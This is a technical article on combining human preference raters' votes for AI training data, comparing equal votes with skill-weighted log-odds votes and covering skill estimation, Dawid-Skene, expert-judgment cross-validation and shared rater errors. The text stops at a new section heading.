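According to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), Grofman came up with the example of the pool of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which prompted Shapley to derive the general rule.

Each strong rater has a weight of 2.20 and each weak rater 0.41. When the strong raters agree, their combined 4.39 beats anything the weak raters can put together, which is at most 1.22. When the strong raters disagree, their weights cancel, and the majority of the three weak raters decides. The label is right in two cases:

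- both strong raters are right: 81.0%
- the strong raters disagree and most of the weak raters are right: 18% × 0.648 = 11.7%

That makes 92.7%, compared with 87.7% for equal votes and 90% for one strong rater alone.

Equal votes and log-odds weights give different labels only when all three weak raters oppose both strong ones, as in the painkiller vote. This happens on 5.4% of all comparisons, made up of 5.2% where the strong raters are right and 0.2% where the weak raters are right. Equal voting is therefore 5.0 percentage points less accurate, and the share of wrong labels rises from 7.3% to 12.3%.

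Raters who are right only 60% of the time still add accuracy because the log-odds rule uses their votes only to settle disagreements between the two strong raters, who are each right 90% of the time. The rule gives a different label from a single strong rater on 9% of comparisons, when the other strong rater and most of the weak raters disagree with that rater. The rule is right in about 65% of these cases, which makes it 2.7 points more accurate overall than the single strong rater.

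The weak raters are therefore needed on only 18% of comparisons. A developer could ask both strong raters first, go to the weak raters only if the strong raters disagree, and stop once two weak raters agree. That takes 2.45 votes per comparison on average and gives labels that are 92.7% accurate. Asking raters in random order until two agree takes almost as many votes, 2.41, but gives 81.5% accuracy. However, asking the strong raters first requires both of them to judge every comparison, and they may not have the time.

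### Rough weights are often good enough

Weights affect the label only by determining which groups of raters can outvote which others. The illustrative weights of 3 and 1 used for the painkiller vote therefore produce exactly the same labels as 2.20 and 0.41, as does any pair in which a strong rater's weight is more than one and a half times a weak rater's. Shapley and Grofman list several such sets of weights, including one where the ratio is more than 20 to 1.

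*Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) lists seven different rules for five raters, and any other set of weights is equivalent to one of them. Here is how all seven perform in the five-rater pool, with weights ordered from the strongest rater to the weakest.

| Weights | What the rule amounts to | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | The top two decide if they agree; otherwise the other three do | 92.7% |
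| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | The best rater needs the second, the third, or both of the last two | 92.2% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Majority of the top three | 91.8% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | The best rater needs one of the next three | 91.8% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The best rater needs any one other | 91.4% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The best rater decides | 90.0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Equal votes | 87.7% |

For this pool, any of the other six rules would be more accurate than equal voting, as long as the developer ranks the raters correctly.

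If the developer instead doubles the weight of two of the five raters chosen at random, average accuracy falls to 85.6%, which is worse than with equal votes. Berend and Chernyavsky (2008) proved in *Effectiveness of Weighted Majority Rules with Random Decision Power Distribution* that equal weights are the most accurate choice whenever weights are assigned to raters at random. Seniority and hours worked are poor reasons for extra weight unless they correlate with accuracy.

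### When equal votes lose nothing

Equal voting is as accurate as weighted voting when both rules give the same label for every pattern of votes, except patterns where the log-odds totals tie and either label is equally good. With an odd number of raters who all beat chance, the developer has to check only the pattern in which the weakest raters form the smallest possible majority and everyone else votes the other way. If that majority has at least as much total log-odds weight as the other side, so does every other majority, and equal voting is optimal.

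The five-rater pool fails this test, with 1.22 against 4.39. It would pass if the three weak raters had a competence of at least 0.81, or if they stayed at 0.6 and the two strong raters had a competence of at most 0.65.

Equal votes are always the right choice when raters are equally competent. Ai and colleagues give the example of asking one language model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The model may well repeat the same mistake, though, and then no choice of weights will help.

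With three raters who all beat chance, the most accurate rule is either majority voting or following the strongest rater alone. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?* explains that majority voting is more accurate if the two weaker raters' weights add up to more than the strongest rater's. If they add up to less, the strongest rater should decide, because even agreement between the other two isn't enough evidence to overrule that rater.

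| Competences | Two weaker weights together | Strongest weight | Majority | Best rater | Loss from equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.69 | 1.39 | 82.6% | 80.0% | None |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 1.2 points |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 79.2% | 90.0% | 10.8 points |

The first two rows differ only in the weakest rater, whose competence drops from 0.7 to 0.6. This makes the other 0.7 rater useless too, because the two together can no longer overrule the best rater. Shapley and Grofman give a similar example in the opposite direction. With competences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the best rater should decide. If the weakest rater improves to 0.65, all three should have equal votes.

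In cases like these, the optimal rule changes abruptly without a jump in accuracy. In Shapley and Grofman's example, the optimal rule switches when the improving rater's accuracy reaches about 0.609, where both rules are right 70% of the time. A developer who picks the wrong rule near that point loses almost no accuracy.

In larger groups, the best rater should decide alone only if that rater's weight is greater than the combined weight of all the others. In the five-rater pool, one of the strong raters would need a competence of about 0.97 to outweigh the other four.

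Log-odds weights can help a developer choose which raters to add, even if all votes will count equally. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan proved that adding two raters to an odd-sized group improves its majority vote if their two weights add up to more than the weight of the group's most accurate member. For example, two newcomers with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.65 improve the majority vote of any odd-sized group of raters at 0.70, even though they lower the group's average accuracy. Two newcomers at 0.60 don't meet the condition if the group already has a member at 0.90. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so newcomers who don't meet it won't necessarily make the vote less accurate. The last two weak raters in the five-rater pool don't meet it, and they do make the vote less accurate.

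With log-odds weights, adding a rater of known competence never makes the labels less accurate. At worst, the new vote has too little weight to change any label.

### Rarely optimal, but often close

Nobody seems to know how often real groups of preference raters meet the condition for equal votes, but there are results for simulated raters. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (Berend and Sapir, 2002) reports simulations in which each rater's competence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With five raters, equal voting was the optimal rule in 2.2% of groups, the least often of all seven rules. Letting the best rater decide was optimal in 19.9%. The rule with weights 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 was optimal most often, in 22.9% of groups.

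How often equal voting is optimal depends on the size of the group and the competence of its raters. With three raters, equal voting was optimal in 32% of groups, and following the best rater alone was optimal in the other 68%. With seven raters, equal voting was optimal in less than 1% of groups. When competences clustered higher, with an average of 0.875, equal voting was optimal in 13% of five-rater groups.

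Berend and Sapir warn that these numbers, though very poor for equal voting, should not be read as a ranking by accuracy. To be optimal, equal voting has to give the better label even in its most difficult case. With 11 raters, that case is the six least competent outvoting the five most competent, and equal voting will usually give the worse label there. But such a vote is uncommon, and when it happens the evidence may be nearly balanced.

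If five raters have competences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, equal votes are 88.7% accurate and votes weighted by the log-odds of competence are 89.1% accurate. The two methods give different answers only when the two better raters disagree with all three of the others. The weighted vote then picks the better pair's answer, because their combined weight is 2.77 and the other three have only 2.54. The difference in accuracy is only 0.4 points because this split occurs on 3.1% of comparisons, and the better pair is right in only 56% of those.

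The accuracy lost by using equal votes depends on how often equal and skill-weighted votes produce different labels, and on how strongly the evidence favors the weighted label when they do. In the original five-rater pool, the evidence favors the weighted label 96 to 4.

For randomly drawn raters, the average loss falls between the losses in these two examples. If competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a majority of five raters is right as often, on average, as a majority of five raters who each have a competence of 0.75.

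| Competences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random single rater | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Equal votes | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| Best rater decides | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Log-odds weights | 88.3% | 93.9% |
| Average loss from equal votes | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |

With five raters, equal voting is almost never optimal, but most of the improvement over a single random rater comes from collecting more votes. Going from one random rater to five equal votes adds 14.6 points of accuracy, and weighting the five votes by skill adds another 4.3 on average.

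Skill probably spans a narrower range than 0.5 to 1 among raters who have passed a screening test, which would make the loss from equal voting smaller. Compared with five identical raters at the same average, differences in skill add only about 1.5 points to the five-rater pool's accuracy under equal votes, but more than 6 under log-odds weights.

Li gives an upper limit of ½e^(−S/2) on the error rate of the log-odds rule, where S is the sum of (2p − 1)² over all raters and p is a rater's competence. For a given average competence, S is larger when the raters differ more, so the limit is lower.

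Shapley and Grofman, and Grofman and colleagues in another paper, suggest that weights add little to a simple majority in large groups. With five copies of the five-rater pool, or 10 strong raters and 15 weak ones, equal votes are right 99.4% of the time and log-odds weights 99.95%. The difference is only about half a percentage point, but equal voting makes 13 times as many errors. In practice, hardly anyone buys 25 votes on one comparison, and real raters' errors aren't independent enough to reach such figures.

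### One rater against a large pool

A majority vote can do badly even in a large pool if the average rater is barely better than chance. With 1,000 raters who are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right slightly less than 90% of the time. A single rater who is right 90% of the time does about as well, and does better if the pool's average accuracy is any lower than 52%.

This happens because the correct answer gets only about 520 votes on average, and chance typically moves the count by about 16 votes. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of raters, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. A small edge therefore eventually becomes decisive, though it can take a great many raters.

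Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, give approximate conditions under which a pool of n raters does better or worse than its best member. They compare the amount by which the raters' average competence exceeds one half with √(log n / n). If the excess is more than about 0.71 times that quantity, the whole pool will almost certainly beat its best member once n is large, unless too many raters are nearly perfect. If the excess is small enough and the pool has enough nearly perfect raters, the best member will almost certainly do better.

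For 1,000 raters whose competences are spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, these conditions imply that the best rater should be more accurate than a majority vote of the whole pool when their average competence is below about 53.4%, and less accurate when it is above about 55.9%. The theorem describes very large pools, but it works well enough for a pool of this size. At an average of 53%, the majority is right about 99% of the time and the best rater about 99.9%. At 56%, the majority is wrong only a few times in a million, which no single rater is likely to match.

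A workforce this inaccurate would be unusual, as would one with members who are almost always wrong. On a specialist subject, though, an average accuracy close to one half is plausible. Laypeople choosing between two unfamiliar drug doses may do little better than chance, and asking hundreds of them could be less useful than asking one pharmacist.

The developer can count both the pharmacist's vote and the crowd's, weighted by skill. If the pharmacist is right with probability 0.9 and each crowd rater with probability 0.52, the pharmacist's vote should count as much as about 27 crowd votes. The pharmacist's answer should then stand unless the crowd favors the other answer by more than that.

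Equal votes can also work well if the developer first drops the weaker raters, which a pass-or-fail hiring test does crudely. Revel and colleagues also studied this for a large population with competences spread evenly from 0 to 1. The most accurate equal vote included between the top 17% and the top half of the population, and they suspect the true figure is close to a quarter. Relying on only the best person was far from ideal, even though that person was almost never wrong. In the five-rater pool, dropping two of the weak raters and counting the other three votes equally gives 91.8% accuracy, less than a percentage point below log-odds weights.

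## Estimating raters' skill, and when equal votes beat estimated weights

Votes weighted by log-odds are at least as accurate as equal votes when the developer knows each rater's competence. In practice the developer has to estimate competence, either by testing raters on gold questions or from how their votes agree. With little testing, some raters get far too much weight by chance, and the labels can be less accurate than under equal votes.

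### Counting right answers

A rater who gets k out of m gold questions right has an estimated competence of k/m, and so a weight of log(k/(m − k)). For 16 right out of 20, the weight is log 4, or 1.39. If the rater's true competence is 0.7, the estimate is typically off by about 20 percentage points after five questions, 10 after 20 questions and 5 after 100.

Log-odds weights magnify these errors for raters with near-perfect scores, for whom one more right answer out of 20 can raise the weight by a third. A rater with a perfect score gets an infinite weight, because the estimated error rate is zero.

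Suppose five raters all have a true competence of 0.7, and each answers five gold questions. Each rater has a 17% chance of getting all five right, so at least one does 60% of the time, and exactly one does about 40% of the time. When exactly one does, that rater decides every label alone, and the labels are 70% accurate. An equal-weight majority of the same five raters is right 83.7% of the time.

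Low scores also make the labels less accurate. Each rater has a 16% chance of getting two or fewer questions right, and the log-odds rule then counts that rater's votes in reverse. Averaged over all possible test results, the labels are right 72.4% of the time, assuming that perfect scorers who disagree cancel each other out. That is 11 percentage points below equal votes and barely better than one random rater.

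The same short test is more useful when raters differ in skill. In the five-rater pool, a strong rater gets all five questions right 59% of the time and a weak one 8%. Even so, weights based on the scores give labels that are 87.9% accurate, about the same as the 87.7% from equal votes. Weights based on the raters' true skill would give 92.7%, so luck on the test removes almost all of the possible gain.

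These figures assume that raters are as accurate on real comparisons as on gold questions. Known answers are easiest to find for clear-cut comparisons, and a rater's accuracy on those may be a poor predictor of their accuracy on close ones.

### Shrinking the weights toward equality

Berend and Kontorovich derive a remedy from Bayes' rule. Before testing anyone, the developer describes how competence varies among raters with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The most accurate weight is then

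w = log((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

In effect, every rater starts with α imaginary right answers and β imaginary wrong ones. With α = 7 and β = 3, a perfect score on five questions gives a weight of log(12/3), or 1.39, and three right out of five gives log(10/5), or 0.69. The perfect scorer's vote counts twice as much as the other rater's instead of infinitely more. As the number of real questions grows, the imaginary ones matter less, and the weights approach the true log-odds.

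| Pool, with five gold questions per rater | Equal votes | Weights from raw scores | Shrunken weights (α = 7, β = 3) | Weights from true competences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters at 0.7 | 83.7% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 83.7% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 87.7% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 92.7% |

Shrinking the weights recovers most of the accuracy lost among equally good raters, but lucky raters still get some extra weight and equal votes remain 1.9 points ahead. In the pool where raters differ in skill, shrunken weights beat equal votes by 2.7 points after each rater answers only five questions.

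If shrinkage is strong enough, weighted voting gives the same labels as equal voting. With α = 70 and β = 30, for example, every possible score on five questions gives a weight between 0.69 and 0.92, so any three raters outvote any two.

The developer still has to choose α and β, and can use the scores of earlier raters to do so. If every rater had a competence of 0.7, scores on a 20-question test would still vary, with a standard deviation of about two questions. If the real scores vary no more than that, the differences may be due to luck alone, and the developer should shrink the skill estimates heavily or count votes equally. A much wider spread is evidence of real differences in skill and justifies smaller values of α and β.

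### How much testing is enough

No rule for turning test scores into weights is best for every set of competences, so Berend and Kontorovich analyze particular rules and ask when each becomes reliable.

Their cautious rule sets each weight to the rater's estimated competence minus one half, so even a rater with a perfect score gets a weight of only 0.5. In a large enough pool, the rule works even if each rater has answered only one gold question, because good luck for some raters and bad luck for others average out. The guarantee requires the sum of (p − ½)² over all raters to grow faster than the square root of their number. For raters with a competence of 0.7, the bound guarantees 99% accuracy only with about 360 of them. Because the weights are capped, the rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater.

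For log-odds weights based on raw scores, the guarantee depends on estimating every weight closely. Suppose the developer of the five-rater pool wants a 95% chance that all five estimated weights are within 0.5 of their true values. The published condition requires about 5,400 gold questions for each strong rater and 1,340 for each weak one. These are worst-case figures, and the usual large-sample approximation gives roughly 300 and 110. Strong raters need more questions because they rarely err, and estimating their weights requires observing enough errors.

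Berend and Kontorovich also give a check that requires only the observed scores. If the scores imply a low enough error rate, the developer uses the log-odds weights, and otherwise the cautious ones. Five raters like those in the pool are too few to pass this check at any useful level of confidence, however many questions they answer.

Their simulations are more encouraging, probably because rough weights often produce the same labels as exact ones. They simulated groups of five raters who all answered the same number of test questions. In one experiment, they chose the competences to make the cautious rule look as bad as possible. On very short tests, shrunken weights with α = β = 1 were the best of the three estimated rules, and raw log-odds weights were the worst. Once each rater answered about 13 questions, raw log-odds weights became the best.

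In the other experiment, each competence was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and raw log-odds weights needed about 60 questions per rater before they did better than the cautious rule. Shrunken weights did best throughout, but they had the advantage of using the true distribution of competences. An equal-weight majority was right only half the time because the average simulated rater was no better than chance. Screened raters are much more accurate than that, so the experiment is more useful for comparing the estimated rules with each other than with equal votes.

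### Estimating skill from the votes alone

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' skill without known answers. The developer guesses the labels, usually by majority vote, and scores each rater against those guesses. The developer then uses the scores to weight the raters' votes, which produces new labels, and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

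Here are six comparisons with votes from five raters. Response A is correct every time, but the developer doesn't know that.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

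In the first round, the developer scores each rater against the last column. Raters 1 and 2 match it five times out of six, raters 3 and 4 four times, and rater 5 three times. The developer adds one imaginary right and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's score to avoid infinite weights. The weights are then log(6/2) = 1.10 for raters 1 and 2, log(5/3) = 0.51 for raters 3 and 4, and log(4/4) = 0 for rater 5. A now wins comparison 6 by 2.20 to 1.02, so the label for that comparison changes from B to A. The other labels stay the same.

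In the second round, raters 1 and 2 match all six labels, raters 3 and 4 match three, and rater 5 matches two. Their weights become 1.95, 1.95, 0, 0 and −0.51. The new weights change no labels, so the procedure stops with all six correct.

The method corrects comparison 6 only because raters 1 and 2 sided with the majority more often on the other comparisons. If the other three raters had been right this time, the votes would look the same and the method would have introduced an error. It also becomes overconfident on so little data. The weights imply odds of about 3 to 1 that A is the right label for comparison 6 after the first round, and more than 80 to 1 after the second, although no votes were added.

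The full method keeps a probability for each label instead of a firm guess, and it estimates different kinds of mistakes separately. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give the formulas for votes that can be A, B or a tie. Each rater j has a table of probabilities C(t, k), the chance of voting k when the true answer is t. Given the current tables, the probability that t is the true answer to a comparison is proportional to

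π(t) × the product of C(t, vote) over everyone who voted,

where π(t) is the overall share of comparisons with answer t. The developer then updates C(t, k) to the share of the time rater j voted k on comparisons with answer t, counting each comparison by the probability that t is its answer. These tables can capture habits that a single competence figure misses, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. But they contain six independent numbers for each rater, and someone with few votes gives the developer little to estimate them from.

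Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. For plain votes between two options, swapping all the labels in any solution and replacing each competence p with 1 − p gives an equally good fit. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the sensible one of the two, provided most raters are better than chance.

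Raters who make the same mistakes can get high weights because they agree with one another. People with minority values can look like careless raters because they often disagree with the others.

The method also needs several votes on the same comparison, which most preference datasets don't have. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how little a developer can learn from a single vote. Suppose 73% of honest votes on a comparison would go to A, and the developer knows this but not whether someone has flipped the recorded label. If there is a 50% chance of a flip, even the best possible guess about whether it happened will be wrong 27% of the time, because 27% of honest votes would go to B.

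A reward model can partly make up for missing overlap by linking similar comparisons, so no two raters have to judge the same pair. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model together with a trust value α for each rater. They set the probability that the rater picks response A over B to σ(α(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. Training pushes α up for raters who agree with the reward model, toward zero for those who guess, and below zero for those who consistently oppose it. The mirror-image problem remains, because reversing the signs of all the scores and trust values leaves the probabilities unchanged. In simulations where reliable raters were the majority, the method learned the correct scores rather than the reversed ones about 99% of the time.

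### Whether measured skill carries over to new questions

There is a lot of evidence on this from expert forecasting. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts estimate unknown quantities after answering test questions from their own field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The true number was 200.

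An expert's weight is the product of two scores. The first, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, measures whether the expert's ranges contain the truth about as often as the expert claims. The second measures how informative the ranges are, with narrower ranges scoring higher. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and sometimes one expert gets all of it.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of them. However, the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to grade the result, which favors experts who were lucky on those questions.

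Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008 about an earlier set of studies. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be due to chance.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but argued that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it and lowers the weight of those who did well, and the new weights are then tested on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says heads has an 80% chance and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights, and their combined forecast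 is 50% for each side. If one tail is left out, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%.

Cooke preferred to set the weights on half the questions and test them on the other half. He did this for 13 studies, then swapped the halves and repeated it, and performance weights won 20 of the 26 tests. He put the probability of such a result by chance at about 0.1%, but that treats the two halves of a study as independent even though the same experts answered both. Counting by study still favors performance weights, but less decisively, since they won both tests in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two.

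Colson and Cooke then ran a much larger version of this test on their 33 studies, trying every way of dividing the questions between setting weights and testing them. With 80% of the questions used to set weights, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies. Their average advantage in the combined score shrank from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.4 on held-out ones. With only 20% used to set weights, they scored higher in 19 studies, little better than chance. In one study, on San Diego, they scored lower than equal weights at every test size.

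The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, performance weights had lower statistical accuracy than equal weights but were about twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern after extending the data to 49 studies and 530 experts. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the studies, though their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54.

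A preference label has no range to narrow, so this gain doesn't carry over directly to preference data. The accuracy of the middle estimate is a closer comparison. For an older set of studies, Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which performance weights brought that estimate closer to the truth on 74% of held-out predictions.

Individual weights were unstable even when the scheme worked. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights on every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received nonzero weight on at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out.

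The differences in skill seem to be real in most panels. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the experts' answers to each question among the members of the panel, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, and luck alone would produce only two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of panels.

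Cooke wrote or co-wrote these three papers, and checks by other researchers have been less consistent. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant held-out advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke question the software behind those results.

The testing procedure may be the most useful part of this work for a developer. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst could reasonably choose equal weights for a panel if performance weights do better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on held-out questions. Developers can run the same check with gold questions, but they need many of them. In the five-rater pool, equal votes and log-odds weights produce different labels on only 5.4% of comparisons, so only about five of 100 held-out gold questions would help show which scheme is more accurate.

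### Tests on preference and opinion data

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters who compared clips of a walking robot, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. They estimated each rater's skill from how the votes agreed, without gold questions, and checked the resulting labels against the reward that defined the correct answer. Weighting votes by estimated skill usually produced more accurate labels than a majority vote, mainly in crowds whose members differed widely in skill. The simulated raters made independent errors, as the estimation method assumes.

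Huang and colleagues tested their version of the Dawid and Skene method on real votes, using the helpfulness ratings of MultiPref's 227 raters and 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They then trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the resulting labels, giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed. The baseline used labels from equally weighted votes.

Their complete method improved 32 of 36 win rates across models, datasets, training methods and benchmarks. With direct preference optimization (DPO) on MultiPref, the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The other model's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% in the same setup.

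Estimating raters' skill accounts for only part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues used the estimated labels but gave every comparison full weight in training, the Llama model reached 45.4% on Arena-Hard and 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2. This version differs from the baseline in more than the weights, because it drops 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes. Dropping the comparisons raters felt least confident about, without estimating anyone's skill, gave almost the same result on Arena-Hard (45.2%) but a lower one on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1%), where the skill estimates appear to have helped more.

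In both benchmarks, a language model judges which response is better. Nobody compared the labels with known answers, so the study doesn't show whether weighting made them more accurate. Labels could also raise the win rate by matching the judging model's preferences.

Some of the skill estimates were also shaky. A few MultiPref raters had reliability scores below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mostly to how few comparisons those raters had judged. Gold questions would help, but giving all 227 raters 60 questions each would take 13,620 votes, about a third as many as MultiPref contains. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each of six positions in the list of votes as one person. The scores for these positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but they don't measure any individual's skill.

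Luo and colleagues gave a weight to each comparison rather than each rater. When a label strongly conflicts with the prediction of the model being trained, their method reduces or reverses the label's influence. In simulations with known answers, the method caught 95% of flipped labels on clear-cut comparisons and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct ones.

They also trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. The weighted method caught only about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the other labels. A separate reward model judged the trained models against one trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time and the weighted method 55.1%. With no flips, the weighted method won 52.8%, so some of its advantage doesn't come from repairing the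 artificial errors. The experiment had one label per comparison and no group of raters, so it didn't test the method against equal votes.

For opinions, the form of the vote may matter more than the weighting. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older relatives. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers used up to 20 people's answers to predict how the other 19 would answer. They tried two methods, one that averaged the answers and pulled the result toward the typical distribution, and a small neural network that could learn how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

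When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the network hardly helped. It needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five options it needed about 10, and with 11 options it needed 54% fewer people than averaging. This is partly because detailed answers reveal people's habits. If someone usually gives harsh scores, a mildly negative answer from that person suggests that others will be positive, but a yes or no doesn't show how negative the answer was.

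Kagrecha and colleagues measured success against the answers of real people who had taken no part in the prediction. This check is suitable when the target is a population's opinion, but it can't show who is right about a fact. The network also needs extra answers for training. In their worked example, a project with 10,000 questions and 20 people per question would need 20% fewer answers with the training answers included, compared with at least 29% fewer once the network is trained. Many developers already collect graded votes on pairs of responses but reduce them to a winner, sometimes allowing ties, before training a reward model.

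## Errors that raters share

Log-odds weights are guaranteed to be the most accurate only if raters err independently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence each other can still go wrong together because something misleads them all, such as the same evidence, the same way of thinking or a noisy room. In preference data, the responses themselves can mislead raters in this way. If the response with the wrong painkiller dose is friendlier and better laid out, it will tempt every rater who doesn't look up the dose.

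### Why more votes don't correct a shared error

Suppose that on 75% of comparisons, each rater is right with probability 0.8. On the other 25%, the wrong answer is more persuasive, and each rater is right with probability 0.2. Within each kind of comparison, raters err independently.

| Raters voting | Ordinary comparisons | Misleading comparisons | All comparisons | Forecast assuming independent errors |
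|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 80.0% | 20.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 5.8% | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| Majority of nine | 98.0% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| Very large panel | 100% | 0% | 75.0% | 100% |

The last column shows what a developer would expect after learning only that each rater is right 65% of the time. Larger panels are again more accurate on the ordinary comparisons and less accurate on the misleading ones, so no panel's overall accuracy exceeds 75%, the share of ordinary comparisons.

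Unanimous votes are less reliable than they seem. When all five raters agree, they are right 75% of the time, compared with 96% if their errors were independent.

Weighting the votes can't help in this pool, since all the raters are equally good and have the same weakness. The developer also can't reverse the votes on misleading comparisons, because there is no way to identify those comparisons from the votes. Most raters agree on an answer whether or not a comparison is misleading. That answer is correct three times out of four, so following the majority is still the best the developer can do with these raters' votes alone. Doing better requires another source of information, such as a rater who checks the facts.

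### How agreement scores reward the mistake

Suppose a careful rater joins the group and is right 80% of the time on both kinds of comparison. This rater's competence is 0.8, compared with 0.65 for everyone else.

Suppose the developer has no gold questions and scores each rater by how often they match the majority of a large pool. The other raters choose the popular answer 80% of the time on both kinds of comparison, so they score 80%. The careful rater matches the majority on 80% of ordinary comparisons but only 20% of misleading ones, which averages to 65%. These scores are the reverse of the raters' true accuracies. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the same scores if it begins with the majority vote. It then gives the careful rater a weight of 0.62 and each of the others 1.39, so in a large pool the next round produces the same labels, including the wrong ones.

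Gold questions correct the ranking only if some of them are misleading, because the careful rater and the others all score 80% on ordinary questions. On a 20-question test with the same mix as the real work, the careful rater can expect 16 right answers and the others 13, but chance typically shifts each score by about two. A better test would include a much larger share of misleading questions than the real work does and score them separately, since the careful rater gets 80% of those right and the others 20%.

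One way to write such questions is to plant errors in a response. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of long factual responses, with one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, added to one response in each pair. Three human raters judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they picked a winner, they chose the response without the planted errors 76.8% of the time. If ties were broken at random, their accuracy would be about 72%. These averages don't show whether the three raters missed the same errors, which a developer would also need to check.

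Even a perfect test of competence doesn't lead to the right weights when errors are shared. Take a panel of the careful rater and four of the others:

| Scheme | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random single rater | 68.0% |
| Equal votes | 74.4% |
| Weights from agreement with the majority | 74.4% |
| Log-odds weights from true competences | 77.9% |
| Careful rater decides alone | 80.0% |

The log-odds rule treats the four other votes as separate pieces of evidence. If all four pick the same answer, the rule puts the odds in that answer's favor at about 12 to 1, enough to overrule the careful rater. Because all four may have fallen for the same persuasive response, the true odds from their votes are only about 3 to 1. The careful rater's single vote is worth 4 to 1. In this example, no number of the other raters should outvote the careful one.

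### Long and well-cited responses

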